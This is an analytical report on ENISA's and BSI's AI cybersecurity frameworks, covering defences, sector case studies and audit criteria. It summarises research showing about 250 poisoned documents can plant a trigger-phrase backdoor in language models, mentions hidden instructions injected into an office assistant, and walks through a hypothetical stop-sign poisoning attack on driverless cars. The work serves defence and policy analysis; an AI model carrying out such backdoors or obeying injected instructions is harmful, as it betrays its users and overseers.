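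ENISA left these trade-offs to a risk assessment of each system and did not quantify any of them. That is reasonable, since a hospital and a music service should not accept the same loss of accuracy for the same gain in privacy, but it means a team has to measure the loss itself.

### Which defences have held up

Defences against evasion have a poor record. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, described how researchers had bypassed defensive distillation, ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and several defences based on gradient masking. A gradient shows which change to an input will most affect the output. Masking hides it from attackers, but they can often approximate it well enough. ENISA's annex recommended detectors, distillation and gradient masking, although researchers had published these attacks between 2017 and 2020. ENISA did warn in general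 terms that adaptive attackers, who design an attack around a known defence, may bypass some controls.

NIST considered three approaches resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing uses the answer a model gives most often across many noisy copies of an input, and can guarantee that small enough changes to the input won't alter that answer. Formal verification proves a similar property mathematically, but is hard to apply to large networks. Of the three, ENISA clearly recommended only adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation and usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs.

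Adversarial training may also harm privacy, a trade-off that ENISA did not mention. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes attempts to reconstruct faces from recognition models trained in 13 ways. For one adversarially trained model, the attack's success rate was 43% on the standard test but 90% on a more robust test of the same reconstructed images. In the same experiments, simple changes to the attack raised the measured leakage of leading privacy defences by factors of 1.16 to 6.59 on one dataset.

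Poisoning attacks that degrade a whole model are usually easy to notice, because they lower its ordinary performance figures. NIST found that cleaning the training data works best when the attacker controls a large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

Enlarging the dataset offers little protection against backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different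 backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is a crude goal, but the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team taught a model to comply with harmful requests.

Differential privacy has held up better, within limits. In its original form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the only parameter. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns very little about whether the record was there. NIST noted that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which would allow a factor of about 330 million. This is a worst-case bound and the actual leakage may be far smaller, so NIST recommended measuring it by planting artificial records and trying to detect them. Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from copying a model, although ENISA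 listed it as a control for oracle attacks, which include copying.

Some owners instead try to mark a language model's answers so that they can recognise a copy trained on them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports tests in which one such method left no detectable mark in the copies. Another left a mark that weakened when the attacker reworded the answers before training on them, though the rewording also made the copy less faithful to the original.

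ENISA's advice to apply controls throughout the lifecycle depends on those controls working together. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, surveyed 35 defences and found that about 30% lacked public artifacts such as code. They prepared 11 for testing in combination and found that some interfered with each other, depending on the stage and order in which they were applied. The experiments used one small image classifier, so these particular conflicts may not occur elsewhere, but a team cannot assume that adding another defence will increase protection.

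Researchers have built some of the benchmarks that ENISA wanted. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks bypassed more than 50 published defences, and researchers responded with public leaderboards that test models under the same conditions. These tests can be faulty, since a weak attack makes any defence look strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which identifies which implementations of an attack best expose a model's weaknesses. Enforcing a benchmark before checking that its attacks are strong enough could reward weak defences.

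### Language models in a grid of classifiers

ENISA's grid lists two language models, BERT and GPT-3, as supervised algorithms that classify text. This is defensible for BERT, which developers often used to sort text into categories. GPT-3 learns to predict the next piece of ordinary text. That could be called classification, with the next piece as the label, but people use GPT-3 to get essays, code and answers rather than a category.

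The choice matters because many of the controls assume the model is a classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that classical research could rely on a defined task, bounded attacks and clearly separate pieces of data, none of which general-purpose language models offer. If a camera labels a gunman as a policeman, everybody can agree that the label is wrong, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement.

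ENISA's definition of evasion also depends on small changes to an input, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Developers can train the model against known attacks, but the search for others has no obvious limit. Withholding the model's output probabilities also helps less, because an attacker can train a copy on its text alone.

Membership inference is harder even to define for language models. Rando and colleagues pointed out that a model can know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia without having trained on the book. ENISA's lifecycle also has a single training stage, whereas language models train first on huge collections of text and then on smaller, selected sets, and an attacker may poison either.

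The conventional controls carry over better. If the office assistant's search tool uses the permissions of the person asking, a hidden instruction cannot bypass those permissions, even if the model follows it. Kawamoto and colleagues similarly recommended controls outside the model because no known algorithm produces models that behave correctly on every adversarial example.

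## ENISA's three layers of security practice

Under the Framework for AI Good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP), which ENISA published in June 2023, an organisation first uses conventional controls to secure the computers and networks that host its AI (Layer I). It then adds practices specific to AI (Layer II) and practices for its own sector, such as health or energy (Layer III). *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) presents the framework as a guide for organisations that build or use AI and for the national authorities that supervise them.

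The European Commission had asked ENISA to collect existing good practices. The proposed AI Act relied on technical standards that were unlikely to be ready before the law took effect, and ENISA wanted to give organisations something to use in the meantime. It also wanted to cover more than its 2020 and 2021 reports had, including the supply chain and the whole life of a system up to decommissioning. But it reused the 2020 version of the lifecycle, which has no disposal stage.

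### Layer I: the hosting infrastructure

Polemi and Praça pictured an organisation's computing infrastructure as a pyramid of six building blocks, an idea from Polemi's 2017 book on seaport security. The last column of the table applies the pyramid to an imaginary hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight.

| Block | Contents | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
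| Infrastructure | Physical assets | The server room |
| Telecom | Networks and their equipment | The wireless network on the wards |
| IT applications and technologies | Software, including AI | The prediction model |
| Sectoral services | Digital services | The service that sends alerts to nurses |
| Data and data processes | Data that the other blocks use | Patient records |
| Users and procedures | People, other organisations, connected devices, operating procedures | Nurses, bedside monitors, rules for answering an alert |

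AI systems are in the third block, their training data are in the fifth, and the people who label the data are in the sixth. A hospital that examined only the third block would miss most of the ways to poison its model.

The hospital begins with a risk analysis of the assets in all six blocks. For each asset, it considers attacks, accidents and environmental events such as floods, looks for vulnerabilities and estimates the risk. It also assesses the means, motive and opportunity of each group that might attack. It then chooses controls, weighing their cost against the risk it is willing to accept. Polemi and Praça referred readers to ISO 27002 and similar catalogues for these controls. The hospital might discover, for example, that its model runs on a server with an outdated operating system, and isolate that server from the rest of the network.

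The hospital also has to check which laws apply to it. The GDPR and NIS2 clearly matter, but the framework also lists the European Chips Act and the EU's common defence policy, which require nothing of a hospital.

At the end of Layer I, the hospital has a list of threats to its assets, a risk level for each threat and a set of controls. It may also have bought certified equipment. Certification could cover the server but not the model, because no method existed in 2023 for evaluating AI products for certification.

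### Layer II: practices specific to AI

The hospital next extends its analysis to the AI system's own assets, such as the training data and the model's parameters. Polemi and Praça took their categories of assets and threats from the 2020 map, and most of their machine learning threats and controls from the 2021 report. They kept five of that report's six threats and left out the oracle attack without explaining why. A hospital that relied on the shorter list might overlook the risk that someone could query the model to find out if a particular patient was in its training data. The list also omits prompt injection.

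The hospital has to analyse its risks continuously, because AI systems can keep learning after deployment and acquire new vulnerabilities. This is less of a concern for a model that stays fixed until somebody updates it, although the patients may still change. The bigger difficulty is that the hospital has no established method for continuous analysis. Polemi and Praça considered traditional risk assessment methods inadequate for this and called for new ones. Four months later, *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)* (Polemi, 2023) still listed dynamic measurements of risk among the open challenges.

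By the end of Layer II, the hospital's list of risks should include attacks on the model and its data, as well as social threats, which are the layer's main addition to ENISA's earlier work.

### Bias and lost transparency as threats

Polemi and Praça defined trustworthiness as confidence that an AI system will behave within specified norms. They said it depends on eleven properties, including security, accuracy, fairness and transparency, and treated anything that could compromise one of them as a threat. Under this definition, bias is a threat, like poisoning, because it compromises fairness.

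ENISA drew on the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST's guide to managing the risks of AI. It adopted the framework's view that AI systems are "socio-technical", meaning that their behaviour depends on people and society as well as technology, so threats to them can be social too. ENISA also credited NIST with sorting the properties into three classes.

| Class | What it concerns | Examples |
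|---|---|---|
| Technical | Factors that designers and developers control directly | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, security |
| Socio-technical | How people use and perceive the system | Safety, explainability, privacy |
| Guiding principles | Wider social norms and values | Fairness, accountability, transparency |

One argument for including bias is that an attacker can cause it. Suppose the hospital's model starts to underestimate the risk to older women. Staff cannot tell from the predictions whether somebody altered the labels or the training data contained too few older women. If bias is in the risk assessment, somebody is responsible for finding out. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a few practitioners, when asked why poisoning mattered to them, mentioned that it could introduce bias. The absence of an attacker is also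 a poor reason to exclude bias, since ENISA has always counted accidents and floods as threats.

*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) argues that transparency matters because an organisation that cannot explain an AI system's behaviour may struggle to investigate a compromise or limit the damage. The paper was written for ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts.

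However, a threat is normally an event or action, whereas bias is usually a lasting feature of a model, which makes it more like a vulnerability or the harm itself. A model can also treat people unfairly while working as designed, in which case there is no incident to detect and access controls don't help. The hospital would need statisticians and doctors to fix the problem, and its security team may not include either.

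AI threats are also hard to measure. Polemi and Praça wanted a widely accepted scale that reflects shared social and ethical values, but they observed that no globally accepted ethical framework exists. Without such a scale, the hospital has no principled way to rank biased predictions against threats such as ransomware.

These objections apply more to the word "threat" than to including bias in the risk assessment. The hospital could keep one list, record whether each problem would come from an attack or an ordinary failure, and assign the two kinds to different people. Without this record, the distinction is easy to lose. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners often confused security with safety, which in their usage covers unintentional failures.

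The case for calling loss of transparency a threat is weaker, because it mostly makes other harms harder to find. ENISA had also already warned in 2021 that a model whose decisions are easy to understand may be easier to fool.

### Layer III: the sector

Layer III covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which Polemi and Praça found relevant guidelines. They also promised a list of high-risk AI systems, but the layer doesn't contain one. They described high-risk systems as those that process personal data, whereas the AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose.

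For the health sector, Polemi and Praça described how attackers can compromise a connected medical device through the device itself, its communication channels or its software. This would prompt the hospital to examine the bedside monitors that supply data to its model. An attacker who falsifies a patient's heart rate on its way to the server can change the prediction without tampering with the model.

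The recommended reading is less helpful. The four documents for AI in healthcare are an American standard on definitions, an international white paper, a 2016 ENISA report on smart hospitals and another ENISA report on replacing patients' names with pseudonyms. The four for a grid operator are a 2017 report on cybersecurity in the energy sector, a market analysis of connected devices, a general report on how AI could transform the industry, and a report on AI for the cybersecurity of energy systems. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about attacks on the operator's own AI. ENISA's case studies on electricity and medical imaging, published the same month, are more specific.

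After working through all three layers, the hospital has one list of general, AI-specific and medical risks, the controls it has chosen, and a duty to keep both up to date. It has no score, certificate or test for whether the work is finished.

### Ten answers from national authorities

ENISA also surveyed national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI about how they set and enforce security requirements for AI. The questionnaire had 30 questions in five policy areas and received 10 responses. ENISA stated that 14 of the questions were mandatory, but its charts mark 19 as mandatory.

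Two countries offered guidance on security throughout the AI lifecycle, and one of them presented it in a webinar that reached over 500 people. No country reported a course module on AI security. Three said organisations should report AI incidents through the ordinary procedures for cybersecurity incidents. One country published criteria for assessing AI in the cloud. This appears to be Germany, because BSI's audit catalogue fits the description. No country reported having auditors or certification bodies for AI security.

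ENISA's conclusion that the authorities' readiness was low is believable, but ten answers can't show much about the EU as a whole. If each came from a different country, they show only that between 2 and 19 of the 27 member states had guidance covering the lifecycle. Even a random sample of ten countries would have had an 8% chance of including none with AI auditors if five of the 27 had some.

The ten authorities that replied were not a random sample. Those with something to report were probably more likely to reply, so the other countries may have been even less prepared. ENISA was also measuring preparations for duties that did not yet exist, because the AI Act was still a proposal. Several authorities said they were waiting for it to clarify what they should do.

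ENISA recommended repeating the survey periodically but does not appear to have published a second round. Member states averaged 71.53 out of 100 on its 2026 index, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). That index measures cybersecurity in general, so it cannot show whether readiness for AI has improved.

### The study of 139 practitioners

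Polemi and Praça called the number of reported attacks on AI "marginal", citing a survey by Grosse and colleagues in which three of 139 people (2.1%) reported evasion attacks and two (1.4%) reported poisoning. Their wording, "2.1 % of evasion attacks", sounds as if organisations had noticed 2.1% of all such attacks.

Even these five cases are uncertain. Two of the three evasion reports concerned driverless cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. The third described job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances with a recruitment system. One poisoning report was vague, and the other described workers who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

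In total, 24 people said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Five of them described the cases above, and four described ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches that probably had nothing to do with machine learning, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Polemi and Praça wrote that most attacks were on the general infrastructure, but this is true only if the unclear replies are ignored.

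The survey is also weak evidence of how often attackers succeed against working systems. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and as many as 35 participants were academics without industry experience. Another 24 worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models and so had little for an attacker to target. The survey predates the widespread use of chatbots and agents.

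The survey by Grosse and colleagues offers some support for starting with Layer I. When asked about the most pressing security challenges, participants mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. They also dismissed particular attacks for reasons specific to their own systems, most often because the attack was not relevant to how they used AI. For poisoning and evasion, the most common reason was that outsiders had no access to the data. This supports ENISA's advice to assess each system in its setting, since the same model may be more exposed in one company than in another.

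### Instructions or a reading list

Polemi and Praça promised a step-by-step approach, but the FAICP mainly points to other documents. It prescribes the order of the layers, a risk analysis, repeated assessment and the inclusion of social threats, and it briefly summarizes the 2021 controls. Most of the rest is lists of laws, standards, tools, research networks and reports.

Pointing to existing work is reasonable, because a hospital would gain nothing from another catalogue of access controls. But the lists should be more selective, because a security manager with a week to spend on this would not know where to start. A table of ENISA's publications on risk includes the same report twice, and the suggested reading on trustworthy AI puts a LinkedIn post and a magazine column for lawyers next to the EU's official ethics guidelines.

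The FAICP also sets no minimum standard. One hospital could follow it with a thorough analysis and strong controls and another with a short spreadsheet, and the framework would give an outsider no basis for saying the second had failed. It works best as a checklist of topics for an organisation that already has competent security staff.

### What the Advisory Group requested

The Advisory Group's opinion, dated June 2025 and posted in July, suggests that its members also wanted something more practical. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues asked ENISA to write a practical guide to securing AI systems, two years after the FAICP. They cited the 2020 threat map but not the FAICP. Their other requests included:

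- a toolbox for managing the risks of AI, which organisations could use across the EU
- a simple worksheet for small companies that have no security management system
- minimum security baselines for different kinds of AI systems and organisations, with metrics to test them
- standard contract clauses on AI security, and a way to verify that suppliers comply
- a process for reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems
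- instructions for recovering after an attack, including checks that a retrained model has no backdoor

The baselines would supply the minimum that the FAICP lacks, and the contract clauses would give a hospital some leverage over its suppliers. The worksheet is probably the easiest item to produce. The metrics are much harder, because researchers keep finding that defences that pass one test fail against a stronger attack. The opinion does not bind ENISA. It also warns that adding projects to a work programme would not be enough, and that the agency needs the skills and strategy to handle AI security.

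As of early December 2026, ENISA does not appear to have published any of the six items or the practical guide. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence and Next Gen Technologies* highlights a 2024 report on cyber insurance and the use of AI. In slides from the same year, ENISA presented early results on extending EU certification schemes for digital products and cloud services to AI, but described the work as a feasibility study. It listed new evaluation standards for machine learning as one of the prerequisites.

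Only a few of the recommendations in ENISA's July paper on frontier AI (ENISA, 2026) concern the security of AI itself. ENISA advised organisations to protect the devices and browsers in which agents operate, and national authorities to learn to evaluate products that contain AI. It also suggested EU-wide benchmarks for advanced models, with simulated attacks in test environments. These would mainly measure how well a model can attack others, whereas the Advisory Group wanted to know how well AI systems withstand attack. ENISA called the paper's recommendations an initial set and planned to expand them.

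The standards that the FAICP was supposed to precede are also unfinished. *prEN 18282*, the draft standard on cybersecurity for the AI Act from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability such as data poisoning.

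## ENISA's case studies in driving, electricity and medical imaging

ENISA's three sector studies supply much of the detail that Layer III of the FAICP lacks. ENISA and the EU's Joint Research Centre published the first, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues, in 2021. ENISA published the other two in June 2023, both under the title *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI*. One examines a system that forecasts electricity demand, and the other examines a system that looks for osteoporosis in X-rays.

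The attack scenarios in all three studies are hypothetical. Each study describes how somebody might attack an imagined but plausible system. The driving study is slightly ambiguous about this, because its lists of attack steps carry the heading "sample based on a real-case attack scenario".

### Five attacks on a driverless car

Dede and colleagues considered cars that drive themselves everywhere or only under certain conditions, such as on particular types of road. The software usually works in three stages. Perception uses cameras, laser scanners, radar and satellite positioning to locate the car and identify lanes, signs and other vehicles. Planning chooses a route, then a behaviour such as stopping before a junction, then an exact path. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Errors can grow from one stage to the next. For example, if perception mistakes a stop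 sign for a speed limit sign, the car may enter the junction without stopping, even if planning and control work correctly.

| Scenario | Way in | Impact | Ease of detection | Risk of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or lane markings | Stickers, paint or projected light | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
| Tampering with the planning stage | A flaw in the car's internet-connected dashboard computer, or a tampered part | High | Difficult | High |
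| Poisoned stop-sign data | Fake signs that cars report to the manufacturer | High | Easy to difficult | Medium |
| Rogue software update | The manufacturer's servers | High to crucial | Medium | High |
| Jamming and false satellite signals | Radio interference | High to crucial | Medium | High |

The ratings are rough judgements and do not include likelihood. Some are hard to reconcile with their explanations. For example, jamming gets "medium" for ease of detection, but the text describes such attacks as typically hard to detect. The planning scenario was more forward-looking than the others, because in 2021 commercial cars did not yet use machine learning to plan their path.

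The ratings are more useful for comparing scale. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, while a rogue update can stop a whole fleet from detecting pedestrians. The attacker can replace the model without having to manipulate its inputs, so all 16 countermeasures for this scenario are conventional, such as checking that software is authentic before installing it.

### From a "SHOP" sign to a missed stop

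To poison the stop-sign data, the attacker puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". A passing car cannot classify it with confidence, so it stops to be safe and reports the anomaly to the manufacturer. An employee sees that this is not a traffic sign and labels it "do not stop". The attacker repeats the trick with other cars, which makes the example more likely to end up in the model. Once the manufacturer has sent the updated model to its fleet, the attacker sticks an H over the T on a real stop sign. The next car detects a "SHOP" sign and drives into the junction without stopping.

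The employee's label is correct, so a search for wrong labels would not find the attack. Dede and colleagues thought a robust process for validating anomalies could easily detect it, but that would require somebody to ask why several cars have reported the same odd sign.

They listed three countermeasures: hardening the model against adversarial attacks, redundant hardware, and signs that authenticate themselves to the car. Redundant hardware does little if a second camera feeds the same model. Authentication could work, but road authorities would have to equip the signs. For altered signs, Dede and colleagues also suggested comparing the camera's reading with a digital map stored in the car. This seems the most practical defence here too, since the map would still show a stop sign at the junction. It would not cover temporary roadworks signs.

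### Tests on models and real cars

Dede and colleagues also attacked a sign recognition model they had trained on German street scenes. Small changes across one image made the model detect more than 100 signs instead of two. In another image, a sticker-like patch made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". They showed one scene for each attack and gave no success rates. The patch was only a few altered pixels in a digital image, so the test could not show whether a printed sticker would work in different light or from another angle.

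Other researchers had already fooled commercial products, according to the same study. One team used black tape to lengthen the middle line of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and Tesla cars misread it as 85 and accelerated. Another fooled Mobileye, a driver assistance system, by projecting fake signs from a drone. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent set off a Tesla's wipers by displaying visual noise on a screen in front of the car. They also found that stickers on the road might create a false lane, but had not demonstrated this in real driving.

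These tests make the altered-sign scenario credible, because the hardest step worked on products people could buy. But researchers staged all of them, and Dede and colleagues described the evidence in 2021 as limited to theory and controlled experiments. The tests are also too old to show how well 2026 cars would handle altered signs.

### Forecasting electricity demand

The electricity study describes an imaginary national supplier that decides each day how much power it will need from conventional plants the next day. A neural network forecasts wind and solar production from weather data and the characteristics of the equipment. A statistical model called SARIMAX forecasts demand from past consumption, the calendar and population figures. Staff compare the two forecasts on a dashboard and decide whether to switch on extra plants.

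Readings travel from household smart meters along the power lines to a concentrator, a device at a local substation. There the supplier removes names, addresses and other identifiers, adds up the consumption of all homes in the area and sends only the total to its central database. The models are retrained every week. Besides the data, ENISA listed 12 assets, including the two models, the meters, the concentrator and the programming libraries. The actors include households, providers of public weather data, data scientists and network administrators.

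ENISA rated the system's need for availability as low because staff could go back to their old methods for half a week. It rated integrity and confidentiality as critical because false data could cause a power shortage and hourly readings can show when a home is empty.

Four of the study's ten threats concern security: poisoning, compromised components, human error and data disclosure. The other six are breaches of data protection principles, such as using the readings for targeted advertising. ENISA rated the consequences on a scale from low to critical. It rated disrupted electricity production "high", along with burglary, divorce and job loss after misuse of household data. It rated a feeling of invaded privacy "moderate". ENISA did not estimate likelihood, so a supplier cannot use these ratings alone to decide which risk to tackle first.

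The summary of consequences is also unreliable. It links data disclosure only to the supplier's reputation, although a leak could lead to burglary, according to the text. Similarly, the medical study's summary links disclosure to lawsuits and reputation but not to any harm to patients.

### Poisoned smart meters

In ENISA's poisoning example, a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) infects smart meters and makes them report false consumption. The demand model learns from these figures when it next retrains, and the supplier overestimates demand. But ENISA judged that the harm would be greatest if the supplier produced too little energy, so an attacker who wanted blackouts would make the meters underreport consumption.

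The most relevant of the study's 23 controls is a check at the concentrator that compares each reading with the household's earlier consumption, its contract and other customers' readings. The supplier has to do this before adding up the readings, because afterwards nobody can pick out a single faulty meter. Another check looks for outliers in the central database. ENISA also suggested bagging models trained on different years, so that one poisoned year has less influence. This may make the forecast less accurate, because the latest year is the most representative.

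These controls would probably catch a meter that suddenly reports ten times its usual consumption, but they might well miss a worm that lowers every reading by a little more each month, because each home's readings would still be close to its neighbours' and to its own recent ones.

Other controls do not address this attack. Encrypting readings in transit does not help if the meter produces the false figure. ENISA recommended the STRIP test for the neural network, but that network forecasts production and does not use meter readings. The staff are a better safeguard because they can consult other figures, such as the minimum amount of energy they need to produce.

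### An altered X-ray

The medical study concerns an imaginary radiology practice. A scanner sends an X-ray to a computer, where the radiologist enters the patient's name, age, sex and body mass index. The computer sends everything except the name to a model on a cloud server, which returns the probability that the patient has osteoporosis. The radiologist then makes the diagnosis.

The practice keeps three databases in the cloud: old X-rays for training, new ones for retraining, and complete patient files in case of a lawsuit. It has too few images to train a network from scratch, so it downloads one already trained by a large technology company and retrains the last layers. ENISA described the past patients' data as "anonymised" in some places and "pseudonymised" in others, but the GDPR applies to pseudonymised data and not to anonymised data.

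In an evasion attack, the attacker first has to compromise the scanner or the X-ray software. The attacker then adds noise that the radiologist cannot see but that makes the model return a low probability of osteoporosis for a patient who has it. If the radiologist trusts the model, the patient goes without treatment and may break a bone. ENISA rated permanent injury as "high", but "critical" seems a better fit because the electricity study's scale uses it for consequences that people may not overcome.

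ENISA's controls for evasion include adversarial training and defensive distillation, and it stated that neither affects performance or privacy. That is too optimistic, and ENISA had already warned about the drawbacks of adversarial training in its driving study. Protecting the scanner is more promising. ENISA recommended audits by specialists who can examine the scanner's hardware and built-in software, because an attacker without access to the scanner cannot add the noise that misleads the model.

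The radiologist can also overrule the model, but ENISA warned of automation bias, in which radiologists trust the results too much and gradually lose their own skill.

In a review of 215 publicly reported incidents, ENISA (2023) found that ransomware made up 54% of the threats to healthcare. Ransomware would mainly make the diagnostic system unavailable, and availability is the lowest-priority property in the medical imaging study. That ranking is reasonable as long as the practice has enough radiologists to read the X-rays without the model.

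The study's poisoning scenarios have some precedent elsewhere. ENISA imagined a radiologist who mislabels images for fear that AI will take their job, much like the labellers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. A downloaded network could also be poisoned, as some models on hosting sites have been, but those models are not evidence that anyone has attacked a diagnostic system.

### What depends on the sector

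| | Driving | Electricity | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main physical harm | Road deaths | Power shortage | Permanent injury |
| Evasion | Stickers on signs | Not listed | Noise in an X-ray |
| Poisoning | Fake signs that cars report | False meter readings | Wrong labels |
| Compromised components | Dashboard computer, manufacturer's servers | Meters, concentrator, workstations | Cloud accounts, model server |
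| Data protection threats | No scenario | Six | Eight |
| Who can overrule the AI | Nobody in a fully driverless car | Supplier's staff | Radiologist |

All three studies list poisoning and compromised components as threats. The 2023 studies also have human error, data disclosure and six data protection threats in common. The medical study adds inaccurate personal data and an unsuitable or biased model to the data protection threats.

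Evasion depends much more on the setting, because anyone can put a sticker on a street sign but few people can access a scanner. The electricity study omits evasion, which looks like an oversight. The demand model uses current consumption as an input, so false readings could distort the next day's forecast without any retraining.

Availability also matters more in some cases than in others. ENISA rated it as low in both 2023 studies because an electricity supplier or a radiologist can manage without the model for a few days. A car in traffic may be able to manage for only seconds, so jamming its sensors is among the most serious scenarios in the driving study.

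### Where security and privacy conflict

One aim of the electricity study was to recommend how to balance security, privacy and performance. ENISA usefully identified the conflicts control by control, but it mostly left suppliers to resolve them.

The check for poisoned readings, for example, works only on individual households' data, which the supplier should stop handling as early as possible. ENISA recommended auditing the checking tools and restricting access to them. Logs of who did what also contain personal data, so ENISA wanted the supplier to include them in its privacy impact assessment.

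Anonymising and deleting data protect households if somebody breaks into the central database, but they also leave investigators with less evidence. ENISA acknowledged that this could significantly slow the search for the cause of a breach, and offered no remedy.

Keeping details of the model secret makes an attack harder to prepare but conflicts with the GDPR's transparency requirement. ENISA suggested giving customers a separate document explaining that the model does not use their data directly. Consent also involves a trade-off with performance, because the supplier needs permission to collect hourly or half-hourly readings, and the easier it makes refusal, the more households will provide only daily totals. The supplier must also secure an additional database recording each household's choice.

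## How Germany's BSI makes AI systems auditable

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a security baseline for cloud AI services, and independent auditors can check whether a service meets it. Unlike ENISA's FAICP, the catalogue gives outsiders grounds for saying that a company has fallen short.

The audit is voluntary and meant for providers of cloud services that use machine learning, typically to classify images or process text and speech. BSI designed it for common techniques, such as deep neural networks and random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. According to BSI's FAQ page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, federated learning and reinforcement learning would need adapted criteria. BSI suggests that providers consider an audit if their models could affect the security of the service, or if customers need to know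 how the provider uses the models.

Customers usually can't find this out themselves. A hospital that rents a prediction model has to do its own risk analysis, but it cannot see who can change the training data or whether anyone has tested the model on manipulated inputs. An auditor can check both on the hospital's behalf.

### What the auditor examines

| Area | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
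| Security and robustness | Test for attacks and take measures against them |
| Performance and functionality | Measure how well the service works, for example its error rate |
| Reliability | Keep logs and backups, and handle errors |
| Data quality | Use data that are good and plentiful enough for the purpose |
| Data management | Use trusted sources, restrict access and document use |
| Explainability | Analyse whether users need explanations, and provide them if so |
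| Bias | Look for systematic errors and reduce them |

BSI's AIC4 catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security, because BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions. ENISA later treated bias as a threat in its own right. An AIC4 audit does not establish whether the provider handles personal data lawfully, although the catalogue requires access controls for training data.

The explainability criteria let the provider decide whether its service needs to be explainable, and it takes measures only if it finds a need. Because providers have an incentive to find none, BSI wants the audit report to document the analysis, the measures and their limits, so that customers can disagree with the provider's conclusions.

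AIC4 does not repeat the conventional security criteria in C5, BSI's general cloud catalogue, so a customer normally needs both reports. KPMG, which sells help with AIC4, says a provider must already hold a valid C5 attestation. BSI also considers C5 a prerequisite, but says a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue. The double audit is a burden for small companies. Heise's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* describes C5 alone as extensive, costly and manageable mainly for established firms.

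The audit follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than a company's accounts. *Explainable AI*, an article by the German chatbot software maker Cognigy, describes the process from the provider's side. The provider usually begins with a trial assessment to find problems before they can appear in the report. The auditor then checks whether the provider has designed and introduced suitable processes and, a few months later, whether those processes have worked. The evidence would typically include risk assessments, access lists, logs and the provider's own test results.

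Cognigy notes that providers usually do the trial assessment with their auditing partner. This is practical, but it makes the auditor's independence harder to judge, and BSI warns that a report's value depends on that independence.

The report describes what the auditor examined, the checks and their results. It lists a clear remaining risk as an "exception". The auditor's opinion covers a limited period, as C5 reports show. HKKG's *Bestätigungsvermerk* (2025), an audit opinion on the Polish cloud provider CloudFerro, covers the design and effectiveness of the company's controls from 8 June 2023 to 7 June 2024.

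BSI does not choose the auditors, take part in audits or receive the reports, and there is no AIC4 certificate. Companies' advertising makes this unclear. KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification", and T Cloud Public's *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog* credits a "BSI report" with confirming the security of Deutsche Telekom's chatbots. BSI advises customers to request the reports regularly, for instance once a year, and analyse them in depth. The existence of a report does not show that a service is robust enough for a particular use.

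### One robustness criterion, from requirement to finding

BSI uses criterion SR-02 to illustrate the link between its catalogues. C5 already requires providers to manage their risks systematically, under criterion OIS-06. SR-02 adds the requirement that they consider attacks specific to AI when doing so.

Suppose the surveillance camera from ENISA's example sends its pictures to a classifier in the cloud. To meet SR-02, the provider has its engineers review possible attacks every three months, estimate the risk of each and decide what to do. To test for evasion, they alter 1,000 pictures of armed people and find that the classifier misses the gun in 200 of them. They retrain it on altered pictures, after which it misses 80, and management accepts the remaining risk.

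In the first phase, the auditor reads the procedure, checks that it covers evasion, poisoning and data extraction, and asks to see a completed review. In the second phase, the auditor requests the records of every review in the period and checks whether the engineers carried out the measures they had planned.

The auditor would probably record an exception if the July review were missing. If all the reviews are there, the provider can meet SR-02 with a classifier that still misses 8% of guns in altered pictures. SR-02 covers how the provider manages the risk, and BSI leaves the customer to decide whether the result is good enough. An airport might reject a miss rate that a furniture warehouse would accept.

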